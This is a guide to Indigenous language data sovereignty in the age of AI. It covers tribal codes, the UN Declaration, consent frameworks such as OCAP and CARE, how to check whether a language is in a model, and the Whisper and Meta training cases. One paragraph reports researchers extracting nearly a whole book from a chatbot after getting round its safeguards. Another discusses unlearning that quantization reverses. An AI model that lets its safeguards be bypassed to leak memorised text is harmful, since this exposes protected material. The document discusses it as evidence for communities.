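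*Tribal Digital Sovereignty Guidebook* (Satterfield, 2025), published in November 2025 by the American Indian Policy Institute at Arizona State University, is an introduction to the subject. It calls for enforceable codes on data privacy and intellectual property and sets out five values, the first being that data is kin. The guidebook is good for explaining the idea to a council, but a lawyer drafting a code will get more from Leeds and colleagues. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Through data governance, tribes protect “digital land” and build tribal economies* (2026), the institute's director, Traci Morris, advises tribes to put their values into ordinances and contracts, which outlast changes of leadership, and to start with health and financial data because authority over it is easiest to defend.

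That order makes sense for winning cases, but it could leave language until last. A tribe with restricted language may want to pass a short rule about AI training straight away.

A tribal code is hard to enforce against outsiders. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally lack civil authority over non-members on land that non-Indians own. It made exceptions for people who enter into consensual relationships with the tribe or its members, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare. An AI company that signs a contract with a tribal language department fits the first exception reasonably well. A company in California that scrapes a website has no such relationship, and its servers aren't on tribal land. A tribe could argue that losing control of its ceremonial language threatens its welfare, but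 the Supreme Court read the second exception narrowly in *Plains Commerce Bank v. Long Family* (2008).

A tribal code clearly applies to the tribe's own members. If the teacher is a citizen of the Nation, a tribal court could order them to delete the file and the conversation. The code would also give more weight to the promise OpenAI's users make that they have every permission needed for their input. If tribal law requires the council's approval for AI training, the community has a much better argument that its permission is legally needed. Only OpenAI could enforce that promise, but the company would find it harder to claim that it could not have known about the rule.

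Contracts are a tribe's best means of controlling what a company does. Leeds and colleagues warn against terms that choose another government's law, send disputes to distant courts, or let a supplier own "derivative" data. They report that suppliers often accept tribal law if the tribe insists and offers fair arbitration. Their template contract for health technology gives a supplier 30 days to return the tribe's data and 45 days to certify that it has destroyed all copies and derivatives. A supplier could do this with a database but not with a model it had already trained, so a language contract has to forbid unauthorised training from the start.

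They also warn that without such codes "every term of service acceptance becomes a jurisdictional surrender". This is too strong for a single teacher, who can't give away a government's powers by opening a ChatGPT account, but it is a fair warning to a tribal department that accepts standard terms. In *C & L Enterprises v. Citizen Band Potawatomi* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a tribe had given up its immunity from a suit by agreeing to arbitration in a building contract.

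Many peoples cannot use this route. In the UN's *4th Meeting, 19th Session Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2026), a representative of the Winnemem Wintu in California said the tribe lacks federal recognition but still lives in its traditional territory. Federal courts would be unlikely to give such a tribe's code as much weight as a recognised government's.

### The UN Declaration

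Three articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, fit restricted language better than anything in copyright law. Article 13 recognises the right to revitalise, use and pass on languages, oral traditions and writing systems. Article 31 recognises the right to maintain, control, protect and develop cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, along with the intellectual property in them. Under article 11, states must provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without a people's free, prior and informed consent, or "in violation of their laws, traditions and customs".

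Article 11 therefore makes the community's own rule the test, which is the protection the 40 ceremonial entries need. A company that trained on them after an unauthorised upload would have taken them in violation of the community's customs, even if no copyright existed and the account holder had agreed to all the terms.

The duty to provide redress falls on states, however, and the Declaration is not a treaty, so a community can't sue an AI company under it. It gains force when a country writes it into national law. A 2021 Canadian act requires the government to make federal laws consistent with the Declaration, though that duty also falls on the government. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples found in 2025 that many states had not yet legislated even the right to consent. A community can still cite article 11 in a letter to a company, to a university that holds its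 recordings, or to a parliament considering an AI bill. The article is a strong argument there because most governments have endorsed the Declaration.

### The Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal investigates claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. In a 1986 report, it found that the Māori language is a taonga (treasure) that the Crown must actively protect. Parliament made Māori an official language the following year.

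In *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (2011), the Tribunal rejected the idea that Māori should own every use of Māori knowledge. It based its recommendations instead on the relationship between a work and its kaitiaki, or guardians. It proposed a commission that could hear objections to offensive public uses. Its proposals would also have let guardians stop commercial use of certain works and knowledge until the user had consulted them and, where appropriate, obtained their consent.

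Under the Tribunal's proposal, a company that put a tribe's proverb into a paid language app would have had to answer to a commission. But the Crown can decline nearly all of the Tribunal's recommendations, and more than a decade later New Zealand had still not created the commission. The findings don't bind foreign AI companies, though New Zealand's ministries, schools and public broadcasters take them seriously and might refuse to buy an AI product whose maker ignored them.

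### WIPO and Australia's planned law

In 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright, patents and trade marks, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. Under it, a person who applies for a patent based on such resources or knowledge must disclose where they came from or which people provided them. This rule would apply to a company patenting a drug based on a healer's knowledge of a plant, but not to a company training a chatbot on the healer's words.

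The treaty does not yet provide a framework for protecting traditional knowledge in general or for sharing benefits, although members can return to both in a review. By July 2026, it had 44 signatures and four of the 15 ratifications it needs to come into force, according to the Implementation Project, which supports Tribal Nations at the UN. Indigenous delegates have spent 25 years asking WIPO to protect traditional cultural expressions as well, including stories and songs. That would come much closer to covering language, but members have not agreed on a treaty for it.

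*Revive*, Australia's 2023 national cultural policy, committed the government to separate legislation protecting First Nations knowledge and cultural expressions. Much of the preparatory work concerned fake Aboriginal art, so people who care about language will need to check whether a bill covers words and recordings, and whether it lets a community act in its own name. The ALRC's *Traditional laws and customs of Indigenous groups* quotes the view that Indigenous legal systems centre on the group and Australian law on the individual. A bill that required an individual owner would have the same problem as copyright.

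Emily Pugin, speaking for Australia at a United Nations panel in July 2026, supported stronger protection for cultural knowledge and "clearer redress where harm occurs". The specific measures in the speech were an AI safety institute, a duty of care for online services and help with digital access. Pugin gave no date for a law protecting cultural knowledge.

### The July 2026 session in Geneva

That panel was part of the annual session of the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, whose seven independent members advise the Human Rights Council, according to CADE's *UN expert mechanism to discuss Indigenous Peoples’ rights in conflict and AI*. Several speakers addressed the lack of rules for companies. The Sámi Parliament's representative wanted the technology industry to have ethical standards and corporate responsibility frameworks like those in other major industries.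 A Russian legal scholar proposed an international plan of action and a way to lodge complaints when AI violates Indigenous rights. In AIPP's *EMRIP19* (2026), Asian Indigenous organisations asked the experts for specific guidance on AI. The EU (2026) said that AI must not enable the misuse of Indigenous knowledge, data or cultural expressions.

None of these statements created an obligation. The chair said the panel's recommendations would inform the experts' annual report, which was due before the Human Rights Council at its session of 7 September to 9 October 2026. The Council's treatment of earlier advice suggests that this process is slow. After the experts published their study on data in 2025, a draft UN resolution took note of it and encouraged states "to consider implementing the advice therein".

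## Checking whether a language is already in a model, and asking for its removal

Before a community can complain to an AI company or take it to court, it has to know what language material the company has. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders work from research papers, public datasets and the model's own output. These sources can often show that a language is in a model, but they seldom show that a particular word is in it and almost never prove that a word is absent.

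### Five checks, starting with those that disclose nothing

The first four checks need no text from the community. The last involves prompting a model, so it needs more care.

| Check | What a hit shows | What a hit cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Read model papers and dataset cards | The developers counted the language in their data | Which pages or recordings they used, unless they name them |
| Search public web corpora | Any developer using the corpus had a copy | That a particular company trained on it |
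| Read a sample of the hits | How much of the text is really in the language, and where it came from | What is in the part nobody read |
| Read the EU training summaries | A company scraped a named site or used a named dataset | Whether it kept a particular page |
| Test the model | The model can reproduce a text | Where the company got it |

Most developers describe a model in a paper, and many publish a dataset card, which gives a dataset's contents, origin and licence. Whoever checks these should search for every name the language has had, including old missionary spellings and the three-letter code linguists use for it. Developers can also count a small language as part of a larger neighbouring one. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta built its speech models, reports separate recordings for western and eastern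 Poqomchi', a Mayan language, but merges North and South Azerbaijani for some tests. The search should cover collections made for testing models as well as those made for training. A University of Waikato report on building a Māori language model lists several collections with Māori text, including Wikipedia and Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Other language programmes could draw up a similar list.

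The next step is to check public web corpora. Common Crawl copies a large part of the web, and other groups filter its copies into corpora sorted by language, such as FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Searching by language label is quick but unreliable, because Common Crawl's own language detector can identify only about 160 languages, and most Indigenous languages are not among them. Searching by web address works better for a small dictionary, because anyone can use Common Crawl's index to look up which pages of a site it has copied and when. If the teacher's school finds its 2,600 open entries there with a date in 2021, it should assume that several AI companies have had them since then.

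Somebody then has to read some of the hits, because the labels are often wrong. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) reports a manual check of 205 single-language corpora from public web datasets, at least 15 of which had no usable text. Mislabelling can start with a simple mistake. A prison social service in Quebec, trying to reach Cree prisoners, used an online tool that converts Cree between writing systems, believing that it translated. The tool produced French sentences spelled in Cree letters. If the service had posted the result online, software that recognises languages partly by their script could easily have filed it as Cree.

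A random sample of 100 passages is enough for a rough estimate. If a fluent speaker finds that 60 are in the language, the true share is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The speaker should also note each passage's web address, which shows whom to contact. Since restricted material may turn up, the speaker should be someone the community allows to see it.

For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners to define nine areas of Indigenous Knowledge, then used three language-processing methods to find references to them in 417 documents, about 31,000 pages, on the Canadian Arctic. One method picked out more than 100,000 names of people, places, organisations and topics. An expert reviewed a fifth of these and accepted almost 95 per cent. A university could use something similar to find sensitive passages in its notebooks before putting them online. IKTRACE cannot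 examine an AI model's contents, so it does not show whether a company trained on any of the documents it searched. Azin and colleagues ran their documents, all of them public, through commercial models over the internet, but an archive that did the same with unpublished notebooks would be disclosing them.

European law adds a check that did not exist when most of the disputed models came out. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. Those with older models have until August 2027. In its template, the European Commission asks them to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10 per cent of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A university's digital library might make that list, but a school website with 2,600 dictionary entries almost certainly would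 not. The Commission also says the rule does not cover, for example, a model trained only to transcribe speech, so a community worried about recordings may find no summary.

### Testing a model without giving it the restricted words

A tester who uses a commercial chatbot should first turn off the setting that allows training on their chats. Web search should be off too, because otherwise the chatbot may read the school's website and repeat it. The test should use only open material, preferably example sentences with unusual wording that appear on only one site. The tester gives the model the first half of each sentence and asks it to continue. The tester also does this with new, unpublished sentences of the same kind written by fluent speakers.

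Suppose the tester uses 100 published sentences and 100 new ones, and the model completes nine of the published sentences exactly but only one of the new ones. If publication made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the published sentences would occur about once in 100 tests. The result is decent evidence that the model trained on the site or a copy of it. Correct translations of common words are much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned them elsewhere.

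A model's failure to reproduce the sentences is weak evidence that they were not in its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards. They recovered only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue, but OpenAI probably had much more of the book than that. A sentence from a small dictionary, which a crawler may have collected only once, is much harder to recover than a novel with copies all over the web.

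Nobody should type the 40 ceremonial entries into a company's service to find out whether its model already has them. The community can test for other text from the same source instead. If a university's online notebook mixes ceremonial words with unrestricted sentences, the tester can enter the start of an unrestricted sentence. If the model completes it as written, the community should assume that the rest of the notebook was in the training data too. Open models, which anyone can download, are easier to test because they can run on a computer with no internet connection. The right person could check even restricted words that way without revealing them to any company.

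A language programme can also prepare for later checks by putting a harmless invented detail, such as the name of a nonexistent village, into one example sentence on its website. If a future model repeats the name when asked about the language, the programme has strong evidence that the text came from its website. The detail should never be an invented word of the language, because learners would learn it.

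### Whisper and the 1,381 hours of Māori

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, transcribes speech and can translate it into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that had transcripts on the internet. According to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, 1,381 of those hours, about 0.2 per cent, were in te reo Māori.

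Radford and colleagues counted about 117,000 hours of non-English speech with transcripts in the same language. Another 125,000 hours were labelled as foreign-language speech and paired with English text so the model could learn to translate. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) lists 23,446 hours of Chinese for transcription and 11,731 for translation. Context gives a single figure for Māori without specifying whether it is for transcription or translation.

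The difference matters because of how OpenAI sorted the recordings. Software guessed the language of the speech, and OpenAI compared it with the language of the transcript. If the two did not match, OpenAI dropped the recording from the transcription data, but if the transcript was in English it kept the pair as translation data. An English video with English captions therefore became Welsh translation data whenever the software mistook the speech for Welsh. This happened so often that 9,000 hours were labelled as Welsh, which ranked fourth for translation, ahead of French, Spanish and Russian. When the researchers looked, most of it was English. If the Māori hours were also translation data, many of them could be English too, so it is safest to say only that software labelled the 1,381 hours as Māori.

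Some of the Māori training data must have been real, or Whisper would hardly have learned as much Māori as it did. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct text. On FLEURS, a public set of test recordings, Whisper's smallest version had an error rate of 94.5 per cent for Māori, which makes it useless for transcribing the language. The best version, large-v2, had a rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for English.

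Even those figures depend on a poor test. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media assessed the Māori part of FLEURS as they would a student's work. They heard only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly. The sentences were translated from English Wikipedia articles, and the translator had used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. As Te Hiku's own speech recogniser improved on recordings of elders born before 1930, it got worse on FLEURS. A community that wants to know how well a model handles its language should therefore test it on its own recordings, which it can do privately with Whisper because the model runs offline.

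In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, published by Te Hiku, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) ask where the developers of Whisper and FLEURS got Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result (quoted in Willison 2023). Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's training data as audio with transcripts on the internet, which answers none of these questions. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

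The questions still apply if readers find "colonisation" too strong a word for scraping 0.2 per cent of a dataset. A museum buying a carving would ask the same things about its origin. The size of the share is also a poor measure of the harm. Te Hiku's first recogniser used nearly 400 hours of recordings contributed by community volunteers. OpenAI's 1,381 hours were more than three times as many, even if some were mislabelled.

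OpenAI can fairly reply that it gave Whisper away and that Te Hiku could have benefited. Te Hiku's staff did try fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training, on recordings they look after. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation* describes the result as a significant fall in the error rate, with punctuation and a more faithful record of what people had said. Te Hiku still decided on ethical grounds not to use the model in any product. It kept developing its existing speech recogniser, and Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the recogniser's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent on Te Hiku's own test.

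### Meta and the New Testament recordings

Meta's case is easier to check because its researchers named their sources. Pratap and colleagues downloaded recordings of people reading the New Testament, with the matching text, from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other Bible websites. The 1,626 recordings covered 1,362 languages and ran to about 55,000 hours. After cutting the recordings into verses and removing poor matches between sound and text, they had data in 1,107 languages for training speech recognition and speech synthesis. They also published the full list of languages, so a community can find out in a few minutes whether its language is included.

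A community that does not write its language should look beyond the 1,107 languages, because its language could be among the recordings without text that Meta's researchers also used. They trained models to recognise which language someone is speaking on about 7,700 hours of these recordings in 3,809 languages, or roughly two hours per language.

A New Testament has 260 chapters, and a recorded chapter averages 6.7 minutes, so a complete reading takes about 29 hours. Pratap and colleagues note that nearly all the recordings have a single speaker, which makes them well suited to building a synthetic voice. In a small community, people may recognise that voice. The New Testament is unlikely to contain anyone's ceremonial vocabulary, so the main harm is to the speaker, who agreed to record scripture and whose voice may now be used to say anything.

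The First Peoples' Cultural Council's paper, last revised in June 2026, and Meta's paper give the same source for the data. Pine describes the scraping as an "apparent violation" of the publisher's terms, while Pratap and colleagues call the recordings publicly available religious texts. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a publisher can let everyone listen to a recording and still forbid copying it in bulk. Pratap and colleagues do not mention a licence from Faith Comes By Hearing when they describe how they obtained the data. If they had one, the charge that they violated the terms would fail.

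Pine's paper does not include a reply from Meta. The nearest thing to a defence is in Meta's own paper, which argues that speech technology covers only about 100 languages, that many others may disappear this century, and that this narrow coverage may contribute to the loss. Meta's recogniser also made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper on 54 languages in FLEURS. These are real benefits that some speakers will welcome, but they do not explain why Meta could not have asked the communities first. Asking about all 1,107 languages would have taken years, but Meta could have released models for the languages whose communities agreed and added others later.

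Academic researchers used this publisher's recordings before Meta did. *MaSS* (2019) describes a corpus taken from the same website, which then offered audio Bibles in 1,294 languages, all read by native speakers. The publisher sometimes added background music after consulting the community, but those consultations were about making an audio Bible.

### Two removal requests

A user called mmitchell asked for the Māori language to be removed from Whisper on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell asked the developers to work with Māori people on how others may use their data, then retrain and re-release every version of the model without the language.

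Another user, sanchit-gandhi, confirmed in reply that the multilingual versions had trained on about 1,400 hours of Māori, which OpenAI had scraped from the web. Only OpenAI could retrain the models, because it had released them but kept the data private. Before transcribing, Whisper scores each language it supports and picks the most likely, so he suggested that developers set the score for Māori so low that the model never picks it.

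This setting does not remove anything, and anyone who downloads Whisper without turning it on gets the original. It also stops Māori speakers from using the tool in their own language. Someone with a username matching Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona then explained that they were not asking for the data itself, only which recordings OpenAI had used and how it had got them. Nobody in the thread answered that for Whisper, so the request led to neither removal nor disclosure of the sources, though it did get the amount of Māori data confirmed in public.

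Communities can ask more of a university. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project in Canada supports 12 dictionaries, which it builds with Indigenous editors. In 2023 a team of computer scientists working on machine translation asked the project for a complete dictionary file and learned that they needed the language group's permission. They extracted all the dictionary's example sentences in three languages anyway, trained models on them, and presented a paper that claimed a collaboration with the group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous co-editors was at the conference. The organisations concerned wrote to demand that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and stop using the word "collaboration". Azin and colleagues cite the demand as an example of the CARE principles in practice.

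That letter had several advantages over the Hugging Face request. The organisations knew exactly which file the team had taken and who had it, and they could point to a recorded refusal. A university team also has to answer to colleagues, funders and an ethics board. The theft hurt honest researchers too. A group of European linguists had asked the same project for permission to use data on Algonquian verbs, and had offered a restrictive agreement. The Indigenous group turned them down after the other team's conduct became known, and the linguists left Algonquian languages out of their study.

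The project now posts a notice that prohibits data mining and scraping. An earlier version prohibited them "without permission", but the staff did not have time to deal with the resulting requests.

### Why removal is hard

Properly removing Māori from Whisper would mean retraining it from the start on the other 99.8 per cent of the data. Radford and colleagues report results for six multilingual versions, and each would need this retraining. OpenAI could do it, but it would be expensive. Retraining a large chatbot would cost far more, and a company is unlikely to pay that to remove one dictionary.

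Large models also memorise some texts. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised a few, including *1984*, almost entirely, probably mainly because famous books and quotations from them appear all over the web. A prayer or song that many sites have copied is therefore more likely to come out word for word than a dictionary on a single website, and such prayers and songs may be the texts a community most wants back.

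Machine unlearning is meant to make a model forget something without full retraining, usually by adjusting its weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers. The results often don't last. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, as people routinely do to run them on ordinary computers, raised that share to 83 per cent. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on the other facts.

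These experiments concerned English text and isolated facts. Unlearning a whole language would probably be harder, because the model uses many of the same weights for related languages, and removing Māori might damage its Hawaiian or Samoan. If a company says a word is gone because its chatbot no longer gives it, the community should not accept that as proof. A fair test would include the compressed version of the model, at least where the company has released one.

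Removing a language from an open model is harder because people keep their own copies. Anyone can download OpenAI's Whisper, change it and publish the new version. *Whisper Small Maori*, on Hugging Face, is one of the smaller Whisper models, trained further on the Māori recordings in FLEURS. Its error rate on that dataset is 30.5 per cent, compared with 59.5 for the original, though much of the gain may come from learning the habits of the same few speakers. The model's licence lets others copy and modify it in turn. If OpenAI withdrew Whisper, this version and every copy on a private computer would still work. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once.

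### What to ask for

A community should first ask for what the company can easily do, which is to delete stored files and leave a source out of the next model's training data. AI companies train new models often, so leaving a source out of the next one takes them little effort and limits how long the problem lasts. For a synthetic voice, the community can ask the company to withdraw the model for that language, since Meta made separate speech synthesis models for different languages. Withdrawal would stop new downloads from the official page but would not remove existing copies. A filter on the chatbot's output is worth having only for longer texts, because filtering a single word means giving the company that word.

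The letter should also ask which datasets and websites the language came from. An answer would let the community write to whoever published the material, and a written refusal is useful evidence for a regulator or journalist. Pine's list of questions for technology companies covers much of this.

The letter should identify the material by web address, file name and crawl date, and never quote it. If the company might hold an exact copy of a restricted file, the community can send a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the whole file. Nobody could practically reconstruct a long text from this code, but the company can compare it with the codes of its own files. The method fails if the company has altered its copy in any way, and it is unsafe for single words, because someone could calculate the codes for a list of likely words and look for a match.

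A public complaint like the one on Hugging Face may put useful pressure on a company over the 2,600 open entries. For ceremonial material, a public complaint can do damage, because strangers can learn from it that the words are online and where to look. The community should instead write privately, starting with the website that published the page, and ask it to take the page down. It should go public, if at all, only once the page is gone.

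The school should also stop further copying while it waits for an answer. Pine advises communities to publish terms of use and put technical barriers against scraping on any site with language data, or to consider closing some of it to the public. The login that makes the school's terms enforceable would also keep out most crawlers, but it would turn away learners who find the site by chance. These steps won't affect copies that companies already have, but they can help protect entries the teacher adds to the dictionary later.

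## Obtaining consent from the right people

A community that blocks crawlers from its website may still have to respond when a company or university asks to use its language. It may want a speech recogniser for its elders' recordings, or it may want nothing to do with AI. Either way, the decision has to come from the people as a whole, not only the person who received the request. Several frameworks describe how to obtain such a decision.

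### What the frameworks require

Free, prior and informed consent comes from the UN Declaration, which binds no company directly. In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats it as a safeguard for collective rights, so individual members cannot exercise it. "Free" means without pressure or manipulation, and the people choose who represents them. "Prior" means before anyone has settled the crucial details, with enough time for the people to decide in their own way. "Informed" covers a project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, the reasons for it, its possible harms and any sharing of benefits. The people must also agree explicitly. General consent that ignores a project's separate stages is not enough, and neither is accepting ChatGPT's consumer terms, which cover every later upload at once.

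OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. The steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada created it in 1998. Under the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns their personal information. The community controls every stage of a project and can access its data no matter who holds it. Possession means physical control of the data, which makes the other principles enforceable. OCAP belongs specifically to First Nations, so a Māori or Sámi body would need its own rules.

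An outside institution can look after the data if it answers to the community, but the law may prevent it from keeping a promise of secrecy. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014) warned that Canada's access to information law could force federal departments to release almost anything a First Nation gave them, including traditional knowledge. Only a handful of First Nations counted as governments under that law and could share material in confidence. A language programme applying for a federal grant should therefore describe its dictionary rather than attach it, unless a lawyer confirms that the law now protects the file.

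The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to fill what Azin and colleagues call significant gaps in global data standards. The best known of those standards is FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A corpus of ceremonial songs that anyone could download would score well on FAIR. CARE also covers who benefits, who has authority and what harm later uses might do. In 2025 the UN Expert Mechanism advised companies to follow a people's own framework where one exists and otherwise to treat CARE as a baseline. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in the Nordic countries and Russia, adopted its own principles on data ownership and access in 2024, building on CARE.

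Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, has six principles: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. They are more specific than CARE on several points that matter for language. Under them, Māori decide which data are tapu (restricted) and which are open. Data should be stored in New Zealand where possible, which counts against most commercial chatbots. Individual rights have to be balanced against group rights, which prevail in some contexts. Where consent is loosely defined, governance has to be stronger to compensate.

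The newest framework is the engineering body IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (IEEE 2890-2025), approved on 10 September 2025 and published on 14 November. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The practice describes how to write that record and embed it in the data, so that copies of a recording keep its link to a people and place. According to the University of Arizona's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025), the practice counts algorithms and applications among the "data actors" that handle data, but holds the people in charge of them responsible. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, calls provenance a first step.

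That description is fair, because a company could record in full detail that 40 ceremonial words came from a people who had refused to share them. The record would, however, stop the next company from claiming ignorance. An IEEE recommended practice describes what people should do, and only a full standard contains requirements. Funding guaranteed free access for at least the first year, which ended in November 2026, so the text may no longer be free.

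| Framework | Who decides | What the people must learn | Can they withdraw consent? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, prior and informed consent | The people, through their own representative institutions | Scope, reasons, reversibility, harms and benefits | Sometimes; the parties should set dates for review and renewal | States and courts, where national law provides for it |
| OCAP | Each First Nation or the body it mandates | No fixed list; the First Nation controls collection, use and disclosure | No separate rule, but control extends to destroying the data | The First Nation, through possession, agreements and its own laws |
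| CARE | Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies | Origin, purpose and limits on later use | No explicit rule | Institutions that adopt it |
| Te Mana Raraunga | Māori, who also decide what is restricted | Origin, purpose, context and the parties involved | No explicit rule | Institutions that adopt it |
| IEEE 2890 | Nobody; it records whose data it is | Origin and history of use | Outside its subject | Organisations that adopt it or write it into contracts |

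The withdrawal column is the weakest, and for AI it is the most important. According to the UN's guide for businesses, which the Expert Mechanism cites, a people may in some circumstances revoke its consent. An AI company cannot undo training the way a mining company can stop digging. "Reversibility" is on the list of things a people must know before it decides, so a company that does not explain that training cannot be undone has not obtained informed consent.

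### From the first request to the release

The procedure should start by identifying who can give consent, because the company's first friendly contact is usually a teacher or a linguist, who may not have that authority. *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. It recommends working through a community's representative bodies, which already have relationships there and give the community a stronger position than an individual would have alone. All the interviewees said that a project must start from a need in the community. Most of them were non-Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, so the interviews are better evidence of what experienced researchers find workable than of what communities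 want.

The body that can give consent might be a council, a language committee, a group of elders or ceremonial leaders, and different bodies may be responsible for different words. Whoever makes the request should ask which body decides about which material, and ask for evidence, such as a resolution or meeting minutes. Agreeing on what level of support amounts to consent is much harder once everybody knows which side it would favour. The Expert Mechanism encourages peoples to settle this at the start, along with how they will decide.

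Having an Indigenous colleague on the project does not replace consent from the right people. The First Nations Information Governance Centre lists the belief that it does among the myths about OCAP. Such a colleague can explain a great deal, but in that role answers to an employer rather than the community.

Next, somebody has to sort the material. At two minutes an entry, reading all 3,000 entries of the example dictionary takes 100 hours. The work needs a budget and readers whom the community allows to see any restricted words they find. Nobody from the company needs to be present, because the community can refuse to share a word without showing it to the company.

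The company then has to say **what it wants the material for and which model it will train**. "To support your language" is too vague to agree to. The community should learn whether the company wants to build a translator, a speech recogniser or a synthetic voice, whether the same data will also train a general chatbot, and whether outsiders can download the result. It should also learn who else will receive the files and how well the technology works in comparable languages. Storing a file, processing it, training on it and releasing the model each require a separate decision, so the teacher's community, with three groups of entries, has 12 decisions to make and can agree to some and refuse others.

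Many projects discuss benefits too late. People interviewed by Cooper and colleagues wanted researchers to make the mutual benefits clear at the outset, and some mentioned negotiating who would have access to the data. Several warned that apps and websites are disposable and advised keeping the data in a lasting archival format. For a small language, copies of well-transcribed recordings that the community can open in 30 years may be worth more than a share of profits that might never arrive. Speakers and sorters should be paid for their time whether or not the community consents.

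The Expert Mechanism wants the written record to include dissent and conditions as well as the agreement. In the Sara case, which concerned reindeer herding, Norway's Supreme Court referred to the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, although the Parliament had never consented. The minutes of any meeting with a company should therefore state plainly whether the community agreed, refused or has yet to decide. A video or sound recording can help if everyone present accepts it, but it should not contain the restricted words.

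The last step is to ask again before release. Pine adds "continued" to the usual conditions that consent be free, prior and informed, and applies it to the release of models, training data and synthesised speech. Nobody can judge a synthetic voice until they have heard it. Speakers who agreed to the project may find that the voice mispronounces many vowels or sounds too much like someone who died recently. The company should not treat this meeting as a launch event, and should leave time and money in the project in case the speakers refuse.

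For the example dictionary, the procedure could produce these results:

| Entries | Who should decide | What they might reasonably approve | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 taught openly | The language committee or council, after hearing from the people who wrote the example sentences | Training a named model for lessons | Before release, and before any new purpose |
| 360 for members | The same body, together with people who can speak for the members the rule protects | A tool for members that the community runs itself | Whenever access would widen |
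| 40 used only in ceremony | The people responsible for the ceremonies | Perhaps only whether the file should exist | Only if those people raise it |

In the last row, asking again would be a form of pressure. Communities complain to the Expert Mechanism about "consultation fatigue", and a company that asks the same question every six months may eventually get consent from people who are tired of refusing.

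### Ten questions for a company

A community also has the right to question whoever is asking for its consent. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project list ten questions for technology companies in the paper they wrote with Pine and last revised in June 2026.

| | Subject | What the company should explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intent and consent | What it means to build, and how it gets consent before building and before publishing |
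| 2 | Data sources | Where its data came from, how it treats "public domain" material, and how it gets consent from copyright holders and from communities |
| 3 | Consultation | Its policies on sourcing data and publishing models, given that Meta's researchers consulted nobody |
| 4 | Data frameworks | Whether it knows OCAP, FAIR and CARE, and how its policies match them |
| 5 | Engagement | Whether it builds long-term relationships or consults project by project |
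| 6 | Quality | Who reviews a model before release, and how it checks that speakers have their community's mandate |
| 7 | Risk | Who weighs the benefits against the risks, and whether communities take part |
| 8 | Harm | How it keeps poor models from being released, and what it does when a community objects |
| 9 | Benefit | How it pays communities and shares what it gains |
| 10 | Track record | What it has done for Indigenous languages since 2019, and why |

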